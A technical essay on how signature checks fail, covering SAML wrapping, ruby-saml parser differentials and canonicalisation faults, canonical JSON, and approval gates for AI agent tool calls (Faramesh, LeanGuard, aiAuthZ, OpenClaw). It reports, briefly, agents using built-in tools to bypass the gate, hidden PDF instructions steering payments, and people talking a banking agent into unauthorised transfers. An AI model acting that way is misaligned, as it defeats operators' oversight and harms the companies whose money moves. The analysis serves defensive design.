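For *On Breaking SAML* (2012), Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues tested 14 SAML frameworks and systems over 18 months, including products from IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. They systematically varied the positions of the forged assertion, the original and the signature. Wrapping worked against 11 of the 14. Three accepted assertions without checking a signature on them, in two cases because they skipped the check if the signature was missing. Two of those three were also vulnerable to wrapping, so only Microsoft SharePoint 2010 and SimpleSAMLphp withstood every test.

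An attacker with any account at the identity provider could obtain the signed assertion that the attack required. That assertion could be expired, because the service read the expiry time from the forged one.

Several of the broken systems had defences that looked adequate but could be bypassed. Three systems required a signature over the entire message, so the attacker placed the entire original message inside a new one. OpenSAML, a widely used library, compared the ID of the verified element with the ID of the element it went on to read, and refused documents in which an ID occurred twice. But a bug made the duplicate check skip sections with free-form content, so the attacker could put a second element with the same ID there. The C++ version then verified the first element with that ID and the Java version the last, so the attacker put the original in the position that would be verified.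 After the first report, Salesforce began to reject any message with more than one assertion. Somorovsky and colleagues couldn't get past this by hand, but months later their automated tool did, by placing the original inside an element that normally holds a web address.

SimpleSAMLphp copied each assertion into a separate tree, confirmed that the signature referred to the root of that tree, verified the signature there and read the user's name from the same tree. Somorovsky and colleagues generalised this into a rule that verification code should pass on only what it has hashed. Under that rule, an attacker would have to forge a signature to get a forged assertion accepted.

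Sometimes the login code needs the rest of the message as well as the verified element. One proposed fix is for the verification code to attach a random value of *l* bits to the verified element and pass the same value to the login code, which then accepts only an element with that value. The attacker's chance of success is then at most the larger of 2⁻ˡ and the chance of forging a signature. However, SAML's format rules don't allow extra attributes on an assertion.

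### Two parsers in one library

Wrapping exploits two pieces of code that search the same document by different rules. A fix released in March 2025 addressed a flaw inside one library's verification code, which used two parsers that read the same document differently.

The ruby-saml library adds SAML logins to Ruby programs. GitHub was considering using it when a bypass found by a researcher known as ahacker1 became public in October 2024. GitHub then invited selected researchers, including ahacker1, to attack test systems that ran the library. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes what they found. The library parsed each document twice, once with REXML and once with Nokogiri. Its developers apparently added Nokogiri because REXML could not canonicalise XML.

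For the digest check, Nokogiri extracted the assertion, and REXML extracted the digest that it should match. For the signature check, Nokogiri extracted SignedInfo, and REXML extracted the signature value. Splitting each check between two parsers was unsafe because they could return different elements for the same query.

An attacker could therefore write a document with two signature elements so that each parser found a different one. Nokogiri found the element with the genuine SignedInfo. REXML found the other, which contained the genuine signature value and a digest that the attacker had computed from a forged assertion. The signature check passed because it compared the genuine signature value with the genuine SignedInfo. The digest check also passed, because it compared the forged assertion with the attacker's digest, which the provider had not signed.

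The library could have prevented this attack and kept both parsers by reading the expected digest from the SignedInfo whose signature it verified. GitHub points out that the library had already extracted that SignedInfo.

There were two such flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025) attributes one to differences in handling DOCTYPE declarations, optional blocks that define a document's structure and abbreviations. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25292* (2025) attributes the other to differences in handling namespaces. GitHub Security Lab credits ahacker1 with the first and its own Peter Stöckli with the second. Stöckli's exploit came eight days after ahacker1's and defeated the planned fix. GitLab's product was vulnerable. The maintainer released a corrected version, 1.18.0, on 12 March 2025.

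### Canonicalisation that fails open

Older ruby-saml versions also got a patch, 1.12.4, which rejected documents that contained DOCTYPE declarations or were not well-formed XML. In late 2025 the security company PortSwigger showed that REXML and Nokogiri still disagreed about some well-formed documents, for example when an element had two attributes whose names differed only in their namespace prefix. An attacker could again make each parser read a different signature element.

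The digest check was harder to pass this time because the attacker's signature element stayed inside the forged assertion while the library computed the digest. The assertion would therefore have had to contain its own digest, and building such an assertion is as hard as breaking the hash function.

PortSwigger got around this by making canonicalisation fail. Nokogiri uses the libxml2 library for canonicalisation, which reports an error if a namespace declaration uses a relative address, one that is incomplete without the document's location. Nokogiri returned an empty string instead of passing the error on, and ruby-saml computed the digest of that string. The SHA-256 digest of an empty string is publicly known, so the attacker could write it into the document as the expected digest. The assertion could then contain anything, because the digest no longer depended on it.

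Boyer's standard required implementations to report a failure on any document with relative namespace addresses, like this one. libxml2 reported the failure, but the report never reached the code that decided whether to allow the login.

INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, in *CVE-2025-66568* (2025). It lists versions up to 1.12.4 as vulnerable and 1.18.0 as fixed. The entry appeared in December, nine months after 1.18.0 became available. The PHP library xmlseclibs had the same flaw in version 3.1.3 and fixed it in 3.1.4, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66578* (2025). PortSwigger found that two other tools, the XMLSec Library and Shibboleth's xmlsectool, were not vulnerable.

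The same failure can affect SignedInfo. If SignedInfo canonicalises to an empty string, the provider's signature covers nothing and remains valid on every other document that fails the same way. GCVE's *GHSA-C4CC-X928-VJW9* (2025) warns that an attacker could obtain one such signature and reuse it indefinitely. As in the first section, the canonical form gives different requests the same bytes. *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (Brömme, 2026) calls it "sentinel collapse" when a value that stands for "nothing" coincides with a valid one, and the empty string fits that description.

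The attacker still needs something signed by the provider. PortSwigger considers signed assertions hard to obtain and says most services accept each one only once, so it used other documents signed with the same key, such as error messages and the public files that describe a provider's service. Somorovsky and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2012 in the OneLogin toolkits, which accepted anything the provider had signed. A service therefore has to check that the signature is valid and that it covers the right kind of element.

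PortSwigger may be too optimistic about assertions being single-use. A valid signature shows that an assertion is genuine, but not that it is unused, and the SAML specification doesn't settle which layer must keep the list of used assertions. According to *Chai* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to find misused cryptography, some libraries keep the list, while many leave that to the application. In one widely deployed identity service, the library relied on the application to keep the list, but the application never received the assertion, so a single captured response worked repeatedly.

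### What the service has to guarantee

PortSwigger's attack shows that a verifier must reject the message when canonicalisation fails. For xmlseclibs, INCIBE advises treating an exception or an empty result from canonicalisation as fatal and stopping the verification. The 2012 code that skipped the check when a signature was missing broke the same rule, because it treated a check that never ran as one that had passed.

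The wrapping attacks show that the application must read only the bytes that the service verified. W3C advises libraries to keep the exact bytes that went into the digest and hand them to the application. Its other reason for this advice is a true race. A document may refer to content on another server, which can send something different if the application fetches the content again after verification. SSOReady, which sells login software, also argues that the recipient can trust only the canonicalised version of a message, not the message as it arrived.

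This rule has to apply at every layer. In the March 2025 attack, the hashed bytes came from the forged assertion, so reading the name from them would not have helped. The library also has to read the expected digest from the verified bytes of SignedInfo. If it follows the rule throughout, an empty canonical form is harmless, because it contains neither a digest nor a user name.

Following it can be awkward. Companies often verify signatures on a separate gateway, which forwards the whole document without indicating which element it checked. Boyer mentions that the canonical form also drops the declarations that mark certain attributes as IDs, so a program that looks up elements by ID may no longer find them.

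### Repair the libraries, restrict the XML or sign raw bytes

PortSwigger argues that a series of small patches leaves a fragile design in place, and that maintainers should restructure the libraries even if this breaks programs that depend on them. The maintainer of ruby-saml gave more weight to keeping those programs working. ahacker1 proposed both an incompatible fix and a compatible one, and the release stayed compatible and kept both parsers.

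PortSwigger sees the second parser as the root of the problem, while GitHub blames the missing link between the digest and the signature. The evidence so far supports GitHub's diagnosis, since version 1.18.0 kept both parsers and INCIBE lists it as safe from the empty-string attack. A second parser still adds risk, because every future change to the code has to preserve that link. The practical reason for repair is that a service can install a better library without asking any identity provider to change what it sends.

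Another approach is to accept less XML. Microsoft advises applications to check the positions of the signature and of the data it refers to. Somorovsky and colleagues cite research in which strict format rules that left no room for free-form content stopped wrapping, but each application needed its own hand-written rules and checking them was slow. W3C tried to simplify the standard. Its XML Signature 2.0 has separate steps for selecting, canonicalising and verifying data and disallows generic transforms. The accompanying *Canonical XML Version 2.0* (2013) was meant partly to reduce the attack surface, but W3C published it only as an informative note. Two narrower fixes, Salesforce's limit of one assertion and ruby-saml's ban on DOCTYPE declarations, each stopped the known attack, but researchers then found another in what was still allowed.

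The most radical remedy is to do without canonicalisation. JSON Web Signature encodes the header and the content in characters that survive transport unchanged, joins them with a dot and signs the resulting string. The recipient decodes the header to see which algorithm to use, verifies the string exactly as it arrived and only then decodes the content. The recipient doesn't have to search for a signed element, or put the received bytes through a procedure that could fail or return something else before checking the signature.

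*A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (Fujie and Suzuki, 2026) compared this design with one that canonicalises, by testing three formats for digital credentials such as diplomas and identity documents. One format canonicalises its data as a graph, a different procedure from XML's with the same purpose. A hostile document of 527 bytes made canonicalisation take 278 times as long as the baseline, and one of 1,196 bytes took 13.5 seconds. The other two formats, one of which uses JSON Web Signature, don't canonicalise, and their verifiers resisted every attack in the study.

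Fujie and Suzuki nevertheless decline to name a best format. The header of a JSON Web Signature can specify "none" as its algorithm, so a careless verifier can accept an unsigned token. They recommend a fixed list of acceptable algorithms and cite earlier research that found severe flaws in six popular libraries of this family.

Signing raw bytes also leaves other uses of a token unprotected, such as revocation checks. *Chai* describes a system that rejected a revoked token in its usual spelling but accepted another spelling that decoded to the same bytes. The signature was valid for both spellings, but the revocation list failed because it lacked a canonical form. Two programs can also parse the decoded JSON differently.

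XML Signature offers flexibility that a signature over one string doesn't. *World Wide Web Consortium Issues XML Signature as a W3C Recommendation*, the standard's announcement as reposted by Innovations Report, gives the example of documents that pass through several companies. Different people can sign different sections, and an intermediary can replace the outer envelope without invalidating the signatures inside. This is useful for an order or an invoice, but a login statement is short and has one signer and one reader, so it gains little. There is therefore a strong case for signing raw bytes in a new login protocol.

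The design works only if the verifier receives the exact bytes that the signer signed. If the gate and the executor each build the request from their own data, they have no common string to sign, so they still need a canonical form.

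## Faramesh and related designs: hashing an agent's tool call in canonical form

An AI agent's request usually passes through several programs, each of which may parse it and write it out again, so the gate and the executor seldom hold the same bytes. Faramesh, a gate for agent actions, therefore compares digests of the request's canonical form.

### From the model's output to the executor

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. The model calls a tool by writing a tool call, which contains the tool's name and argument values, usually in JSON, a text format for named values and lists. The agent runtime, the program that hosts the model, parses the call and either carries it out or forwards it to a separate tool server. The server parses it again and may then build its own request to the bank.

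The model might write the payment to Marlow Paper like this:

```
{"tool": "pay", "payee": "Marlow Paper", "amount": 4800.00, "currency": "EUR"}
```

After the runtime has parsed the call and written it out again, the tool server might receive this:

```
{"currency":"EUR","amount":4.8e3,"payee":"Marlow\u0020Paper","tool":"pay"}
```

The two texts mean the same thing in JSON. The order of the keys doesn't matter, 4.8e3 is scientific notation for 4,800, and \u0020 is another way to write a space. But if *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two texts and *H* is SHA-256, then *H*(*m*₁) ≠ *H*(*m*₂) because the bytes differ. An executor that compared digests of the raw text would therefore refuse a payment that the gate had approved.

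### Canonical JSON

RFC 8785, which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman published in 2020, defines a canonical form for JSON. It is an informational RFC, not an Internet standard.

The procedure removes all spaces and line breaks between elements but keeps every space inside a string. It sorts the keys of every object, including nested ones, by the numeric values of their characters in UTF-16. Lists keep their order because it can matter. Numbers follow JavaScript's format, so 4800.00 and 4.8e3 both become 4800, and negative zero becomes 0. In strings, quotation marks, backslashes and control characters are written as escape codes, each in one prescribed form, and every other character appears as itself. The output uses UTF-8.

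Both spellings of the payment then become:

```
{"amount":4800,"currency":"EUR","payee":"Marlow Paper","tool":"pay"}
```

If *C* is the procedure, then *C*(*m*₁) = *C*(*m*₂) = *c*, and the gate and the executor both compute the digest *h* = *H*(*c*).

Programmers sometimes implement only part of this, by sorting the keys and removing the whitespace. Python's standard JSON library still prints 4800.00 as 4800.0, while JavaScript prints it as 4800, so a gate in Python and an executor in JavaScript could compute different digests for the same payment. This mismatch usually blocks the payment rather than letting a wrong one through.

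RFC 8785 doesn't change the contents of strings, so "48.000" is still ambiguous if the agent writes the amount as a string. The JSON number 48.000, without quotation marks, always means forty-eight.

### Four traps

RFC 8785 treats JSON numbers as JavaScript does, as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (9,007,199,254,740,992) but not the next one. A payment reference of 9007199254740993 therefore canonicalises to 9007199254740992, and the two references share a digest. If the executor's programming language handles large integers exactly, it can use the reference ending in 3 after the gate has approved the one ending in 2. The RFC advises applications to write such numbers as strings. That works for money too, as long as the schema, the formal description of the fields, allows only one way to write an amount. Amounts can also be written as whole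 numbers of cents, since 2⁵³ cents is about 90 trillion euros.

The second trap is a repeated key:

```
{"tool":"pay","payee":"Marlow Paper","amount":4800,"amount":48000,"currency":"EUR"}
```

JSON's grammar allows a message to repeat a key, so a payment can contain two amounts. Some parsers keep the first amount, many keep the last, and some reject the message. RFC 8785 excludes repeated keys, but the parser may discard one of the amounts before the canonicaliser receives the data. If the gate keeps the first amount and the executor keeps the last, their digests differ and the payment fails safely. But if the executor verifies the digest with the gate's parser and then passes the original text to a bank library that keeps the last amount, the library uses an amount that the gate didn't check. The ruby-saml library made a similar mistake by splitting its XML checks between two parsers. The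 first program that reads the message should reject repeated keys.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows "é" to be written as a single character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent. The two look the same, but RFC 8785 does not convert one to the other, so a payee called "Café Marlow" can have two digests. Unicode's normalisation procedures merge the two spellings, but they don't merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". A payee whose name contains the Cyrillic letter has a different digest from the real Marlow Paper, so a program won't treat them as the same, but a person approving the payment on a screen might. Replacing the name with an account number before the check avoids both problems.

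The last problem is missing fields. Suppose a payment has an optional field, "express", whose default is false. A call can leave the field out, set it to null or set it to false, and RFC 8785 gives each version a different canonical form. A canonicaliser programmed with the default can safely merge them only if the tool treats all three alike. Many interfaces for updating records treat them differently, with a missing field meaning "leave this as it is" and null meaning "delete it".

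The canonicaliser can merge them by writing the default into the canonical form, which keeps the form complete. If it instead removes fields that have their default value, the meaning depends on the software that later fills them in. An update that changes the default to true between the check and the execution would then turn an ordinary payment into an express one, and the digest would still match.

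### How Faramesh ties a decision to an action

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, goes further than RFC 8785. The canonical form there is meant to be the same for all proposals with the same effect, even if they use different words. The process has seven steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, as free text, a tool call or a message in some other protocol. The gate extracts what matters for execution and discards the rest, such as the model's reasoning.
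2. The gate puts the action into a fixed schema with seven parts: actor, target system, operation, resource, parameters, context and "blast radius", which classifies how far the effects could reach. It also fills in defaults and replaces synonyms with agreed terms. The result is the canonical action *A*.
3. The gate computes the digest *h* = *H*(*A*).
4. It evaluates *A* under the current policy *P* and the relevant state *S*, and permits, denies or defers the action. A deferred action waits, usually for a person. That person's approval becomes part of the state, and the gate then evaluates the action again.
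5. The gate records *h*, the policy version, the state digest *H*(*S*), the decision and the time. Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so later edits and deletions are detectable.
6. If it permits the action, the gate signs an artefact that contains *h*, the policy version and *H*(*S*). The artefact can also have an expiry time and be limited to one use.
7. The executor runs the action only if it receives a valid artefact whose digest matches.

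The artefact for the Marlow Paper payment would therefore cover the policy version and state as well as the request. If the company lowered its payment limit at 10:01, the artefact's policy version would be out of date at 10:02, and the executor would refuse the artefact. If *S* includes the supplier list, a change to Marlow Paper's entry would alter the state digest, but so would a change to any other supplier's entry. This is a reason to include only the state that the decision depends on.

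The state digest shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed but doesn't eliminate it, because the state can still change after the executor has compared it with *H*(*S*). The digest also covers only state that the gate can read, which may not include the balance at the bank. Fatmi writes in one passage that expiry and revocation avoid check-to-use ambiguity, but correctly writes in another that removing such races entirely would require locking all the state.

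The last step is essential, but Fatmi describes it inconsistently. The design requires executors to reject calls without a valid artefact, but the implementation notes describe this check as an extra layer of defence. They suggest that the gate could instead issue credentials only after it permits an action. That is equally safe only if each credential works solely for the permitted action, since a credential that allows any payment from the company's account would also allow a payment of 48,000 euros.

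### What Fatmi measured

Fatmi, who develops Faramesh, ran the published tests on a single Apple M1 workstation, with the gate running as one Python process and storing its records locally. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 per cent took 9.61 milliseconds or less. These times cover canonicalisation, evaluation and recording with 256 policies and 64 kilobytes of state, but not the network delay that a gate on a separate server would add. The measured delay is small compared with the time for a bank transfer, or with the seconds a large model may need to write a tool call.

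In the test of canonicalisation, 10,000 variants of one request produced a single digest, which shows that the procedure merges spellings it should merge. But a faulty procedure that gave every request the same digest would also pass, so a test must also check that different actions get different digests. Fatmi's attack tests provide some evidence that they do, since the executor refused all 10,000 attempts to use an artefact for a different action. However, a capable attacker would look for a second action that differs only in something the canonicaliser ignores, rather than pick one at random.

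None of 10,000 direct calls without an artefact succeeded, and neither did any of 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy version. When Fatmi made the gate time out or switched it off, all 200 requests were denied or deferred. Fatmi's list of five attacks does not include a change of state between decision and execution.

The figure for executor coverage is harder to interpret. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts in which an action ran without a valid artefact, and reports 0.9993. By that definition, seven in every 10,000 attempts got past the check, which is inconsistent with the failure of all the direct calls. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose, so the figure may include attempts that the executor refused. An operator would need to know whether the seven attempts were refused, which would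 be no problem, or ran, since seven unapproved payments in 10,000 would be unacceptable.

### A trailing space and a missing field

Fatmi prints a trace in which three calls to send an email have the same canonical form. The second call only reorders the keys of the first. The third adds a "meta" field and a space at the end of the message body ("ok " instead of "ok"). The canonical form omits both. It does not follow RFC 8785, which would keep the space and put "body" first instead of ordering the keys tool, to, subj, body.

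Dropping the space is safe if the executor sends the canonical form, because the recipient then gets the message that the gate evaluated. In Fatmi's description of the control process, the gate forwards the canonical action to execution. But Fatmi also states that the gate does not relay payloads. In that case the executor gets the call by another route and canonicalises it to check the digest. It then has both the original call and the canonical form, and can easily run the original by mistake.

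Unix file names may end in a space, so "report" and "report " can be two different files. If the canonical form drops trailing spaces, an approval to delete one would also match a call to delete the other. Spaces matter in shell commands too, including those that the agent OpenClaw submits for approval, though nobody would notice an extra space at the end of an email.

The "meta" field was harmless in the trace because it held only an empty value. If a new version of the email tool used that field for a blind-copy recipient, the canonicaliser would still remove it, and calls that differed only in that recipient would have the same digest. It would be safer to refuse any call that contains a field the schema doesn't list.

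Synonyms carry the same risk. In one of Fatmi's examples, the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and two JSON calls all become the same action, even though one call uses "release" instead of "deploy". Merging them is correct for a tool that treats the two words alike. But at a company where "deploy" installs a new version and "release" makes it available to customers, an approval for the first would also permit the second. Whether two requests are equivalent depends on the executor, so the list of synonyms has to match each tool. Fatmi includes the canonicaliser in the trusted part of the system, so the design relies on this list being correct and does not check it.

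### Two identical payments

Faramesh also uses the digest to suppress duplicates. The ledger has one entry per digest, and the entry's state goes from "none" to "pending" to "final". The last change is an atomic compare-and-swap, which replaces a value only if it still matches the expected value. Fatmi sent 1,000,000 copies of one request through 64 concurrent workers and found no double execution.

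Agents do repeat tool calls. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that refused calls without giving a reason, and one small model made 271 blocked calls for only 141 distinct actions. If a payment tool doesn't return the expected reply, a model may well repeat the call.

But sometimes a second, identical payment is intended. Suppose Marlow Paper made two deliveries and the company owes it 4,800 euros for each. The agent proposes the same payment twice, and both proposals have the digest *h*. Under Fatmi's rule, an action may run if the gate has permitted it and nobody has used its digest yet. Faramesh would therefore pay for the first delivery and block the payment for the second.

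A policy can allow repeats of chosen actions, but it then allows accidental repeats too, because nothing in the digest distinguishes a retry from a new payment. The seven-part schema has no field for a nonce or request identifier, and Fatmi's sample request to the gate includes neither.

Human approval makes this worse. If the payment needs a person's approval, all calls with the same digest wait for the same decision. Fatmi tested this with 500 waiting calls, and one approval resolved them all. A person approving a payment to Marlow Paper could resolve both requests without knowing there were two.

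The solution is to identify each payment by a pair (*h*, *n*), where *n* is a nonce that stays the same for a retry and changes for a second intended payment.

This works only if the right component chooses the nonce. If the model made up a new one for each call, a retry after a timeout would look like a new payment. The nonce has to come from something that stays the same across retries, such as the company's record of the task. For supplier payments, the invoice number is a natural choice, because each delivery has its own invoice and a retry uses the same one. A company that uses Faramesh could include the invoice number in the digest by putting it among the parameters, though not in a field like "meta", which the canonicaliser removes.

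### When the outcome is unknown

A nonce also helps, though not completely, when the executor does not know whether a payment went through. The connection may fail after the bank completes the transfer but before its reply arrives. If the executor marks the nonce as used only after the bank confirms the payment, a retry can pay the supplier twice. If it marks the nonce first and the request never reaches the bank, the supplier gets nothing. Neither order is safe in both cases, because no single atomic operation can both update the company's list of nonces and make the payment at the bank.

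Fatmi calls the result of the duplicate test "exactly-once execution", but the test ran on one machine and did not involve an outside service that could fail to reply. Fatmi advises requesting a new decision for each retry. This protects against outdated policies but doesn't show whether the first attempt succeeded. The audit log doesn't show this either, because it records only decisions, not results.

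LeanGuard, a gate whose policies are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, handles this case explicitly. For each proposed call, it takes a snapshot of the backend (the database or service that the tool acts on) and computes a revision, a digest of the state on which the authorisation depends. If the action needs the user's consent, LeanGuard ties that consent to the exact action, its arguments, the resource, the revision and the details that the user saw, and accepts it only once.

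LeanGuard records a reservation before it runs the tool, and later records the outcome as success, failure or unknown. A single-use action becomes unavailable as soon as the reservation exists. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the reservation, still counts any quota the action used, and does not retry automatically.

In the payment example, LeanGuard would record the reservation at 10:02 and then contact the bank. If no reply came, the agent could not pay the invoice again until somebody had found out what happened. This prevents a double payment, but the supplier may have to wait. For most payments, a delay is better than a duplicate payment that the company may struggle to recover.

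The executor can recover without a person's help if the bank stores the nonce sent with each payment. When a second request arrives with the same nonce, the bank returns the first result instead of paying again, so the executor can retry safely as long as it keeps the nonce unchanged. Payment services often call such a value an idempotency key. Because the bank both checks the nonce and makes the payment, one atomic operation can cover both steps.

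Sankar and colleagues proved that when LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. The proof assumes that the snapshot is accurate and that every consequential call passes through the gate. It also takes the user's consent as given. In the experiments, a second language model served as the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect evidence of consent.

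On a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, agents without LeanGuard executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and agents with it executed none. Of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped, 338 were changes the customer had not confirmed. When LeanGuard told the agents which rule a refused call had broken, they completed 70.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 72.7 per cent without LeanGuard, and the difference was not statistically significant. These results cover compliance with the policy, not lost replies.

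LeanGuard can also search for a corrected version of a refused call. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can suggest 40 and prove that the policy allows it. The proof is valid only for the state the search used, so the corrected call must still pass through the gate. So far, Sankar and colleagues have run the search only on recorded refusals.

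### Where a call comes from

Even a correct approval record can be useless if the agent has another way to reach the tool. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, in which the agent framework pauses before each tool call and requests a decision from a policy service. The service compares the call with a signed "passport" that lists the agent's permitted actions and their limits, then signs a record of its decision.

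That signature is mainly evidence for later audits. Unlike in Faramesh, the framework itself enforces the decision by waiting for it before running the call. This keeps the time between check and use short, and the framework can run the same call that it submitted. But Uchibeke's security argument depends on the framework always requesting a decision. If an attacker controls the framework, or another component changes the arguments after the check, the signed record does not prevent the wrong action.

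The design does not block duplicates. Its rules may not use outside state, and the same inputs always lead to the same decision, so if the first payment to Marlow Paper passes, an identical second one passes too. The log entry contains the agent, the tool, its parameters, the decision, a timestamp and the signature, but no nonce. Uchibeke acknowledges that an attacker can also split a large transfer into small ones that each stay below the limit, and plans rules that track totals over time.

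Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the reference implementation, tested it in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6 per cent of attempts succeeded, while under the strictest policy none of 879 did. However, the passport for the strictest policy granted no capabilities and set a limit of zero dollars. The result therefore shows that the policy blocked transfers even when people had persuaded the model, but not that it could separate legitimate payments from unauthorised ones.

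Faramesh and the Open Agent Passport do not establish who asked for the action. A model reads messages, documents and web pages as one stream of text, so an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF can lead to the same tool call as an instruction from the finance director. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) addresses this by having users sign their messages. The signature is a keyed code over a canonical JSON object with five fields: the user, the session, a digest of the message, a nonce and the time. The gate runs on a separate machine and, by default, accepts messages up to 300 seconds old. It looks up the nonce and stores it in one atomic step.

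The signature covers the user's message, not the tool call, which only has to repeat the identifier of the latest verified message. If the finance director writes "Please pay Marlow Paper's invoice" and a hidden instruction makes the model propose paying 48,000 euros to a stranger, that call carries a valid identifier. Only the policy on payees and amounts can stop it. Kodathala acknowledges that signed messages do not limit an attack that acts with the user's authority. The nonce does not prevent a double payment either, because two tool calls can repeat the same message identifier.

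Signed messages do help when the attacker is someone other than the owner. Kodathala reconstructed nine attacks from a published study of agent failures. The full design blocked all nine, while a version with rules on arguments but no signed messages blocked four. The other five used tools that the owner may use but a stranger may not, and the simpler version could not distinguish the owner from a stranger. Kodathala wrote that version to imitate the Open Agent Passport and did not test the original software. In a separate banking test, aiAuthZ blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it did so with a list of known payees, which also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

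In trials with two agent runtimes, Kodathala left their own file, web and shell tools enabled alongside the gate. The model used these built-in tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gate. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep passwords and keys on the gate's machine and add them to a call only after approval, so a call that bypasses the gate cannot access the protected service.

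An executor must also verify where a call came from, because a well-formed call may come from a sender with no right to make it. The flaws that developers of agent frameworks fixed in August 2026 show why this check is needed. An executor that accepts only signed artefacts performs it, provided that the executor knows the gate's public key and calls cannot reach it by another route.

The four designs use different formats, so an executor built for one can't verify an approval from another. Individuals have submitted drafts on tool dispatch to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed. None of these drafts is an adopted standard, so developers who want to combine a gate and an executor from different sources still have to agree on the canonical form, nonce and signature themselves.

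## OpenClaw and Cursor: what an approval of a command or tool server covers

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat services such as Slack or Telegram. It can read and write files, send messages and run shell commands, the text instructions a user would type into a terminal. The operator, the person in charge of an installation, can set OpenClaw to ask for permission before it runs a shell command. A person is then the gate, and the executor may be a program on another machine.

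Between February and May 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed a series of flaws that let a command run other than the one the operator had approved. They discovered them one at a time, in software that people were already using, whereas Faramesh's designer could decide in advance what a digest should cover. Most of the OpenClaw fixes added something to the approval record.

### From a proposed command to an approval

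Suppose the company that pays Marlow Paper uses OpenClaw to list its unpaid invoices every week, and the agent proposes this command:

```
python3 report.py
```

The operator recognises the script and approves, but she has seen only the text of the command, and what it does depends on things the text refers to. The system finds the program python3 by searching the directories listed in PATH, an environment variable (a named setting that a program receives when it starts). It looks for report.py in the working directory, the folder in which the command runs, and report.py can contain anything. In the notation of the first section, the request *r* is the two words of the command, and nearly everything else that determines its effect belongs to the state *s*.

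An agent can often write to the folder where its commands run, so it may be able to both propose a command and change what that command refers to. Hidden instructions in a message can steer the model into doing this even if the model isn't malicious. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* advises operators to assume that the model can be manipulated.

OpenClaw's central process is called the gateway, and a node is a paired machine that runs commands for it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, part of the current documentation, describes roughly this sequence for a command on a node:

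1. The node prepares a plan that contains the exact arguments and the working directory.
2. The gateway stores the plan in the approval record and asks the operator.
3. The operator allows the command once, allows it permanently or denies it.
4. If she allows it, the gateway sends the stored plan to the node.
5. The node checks again that the files it has recorded are unchanged, then runs the command.

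An "allow once" decision works for a single execution, so it functions as a nonce. By default, an approval request expires if nobody answers within 30 minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced*.

### What each fix added

The approval record held much less in February 2026. The table lists the main additions since then and the date of the maintainers' advisory on each, which can be later than the release. OpenClaw's version numbers roughly match their release dates. Version 2026.3.7, for example, came out on 8 March, according to *GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software.

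| Version | Advisory | What the fix added |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.21 | 2 March 2026 | The full command text, from one shared canonicalisation routine |
| 2026.2.25 | 2 and 3 March | The exact argument list, and a working directory that is not a symbolic link |
| 2026.2.26 | 2 March | An immutable plan, prepared before the operator decides |
| 2026.3.1 | 2 March | The resolved path of the executable |
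| 2026.3.2 | 3 March | A repair to a normalising step that had changed what some commands meant |
| 2026.3.8 | 12 March | A snapshot of the script file |
| 2026.3.11 | 13 March | Refusal unless OpenClaw can identify exactly one script file |
| 2026.4.2 | 7 April | The same treatment of environment variable names at approval and execution |
| 2026.4.12 | 17 April | Refusal of programs that bundle many commands in one file |
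| 2026.5.18 | 2 July | Repairs for arguments that changed on their way through a shell |

The first fix dealt with Windows commands whose approval text could omit some of the arguments. According to OSV's *GHSA-5v6x-rfc3-7qfr* (2026), OpenClaw now canonicalises the whole command and uses one shared routine to validate it, match it to an approval and write the text for execution and audit. Sharing the routine matters more than its particular rules, because separate routines can start to treat the same command differently if somebody edits only one.

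The approval still identified a command by its display text. OpenClaw had trimmed spaces from the ends of arguments in that text, but the executor used the untrimmed originals. OSV's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) warns that the operator could therefore see one program and run another. Even without trimming, display text is a poor identifier, because an operating system starts a program with a list of separate strings, and two different lists can produce the same text, and so the same digest, when joined with spaces. Version 2026.2.25 tied approval requests from the command line to the exact list, and version 2026.2.26 required the list for every approval of a command on a node.

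OpenClaw needed two releases to fix its check of the working directory. The gateway compared the directory's path as text, and the node looked it up again later, so a symbolic link could lead somewhere else by then. Version 2026.2.25 refused a working directory that was itself a link, according to GCVE's *GHSA-MWCG-WFQ3-4GJC* (2026). But a link higher up in the path had the same effect, so the next release also refused paths with a link that somebody could replace. The O_NOFOLLOW flag in Unix has the same limit as the first fix, because it checks only the last component of a path.

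That release, 2026.2.26, also introduced the plan. GCVE's *GHSA-F7WW-2725-QVW2* (2026) lists the plan's canonical fields as the arguments, the working directory, the agent and the session. If a caller later sends different values, the gateway discards them and forwards the stored ones. This is the simple remedy from the first section, in which the gate passes its own copy to the executor.

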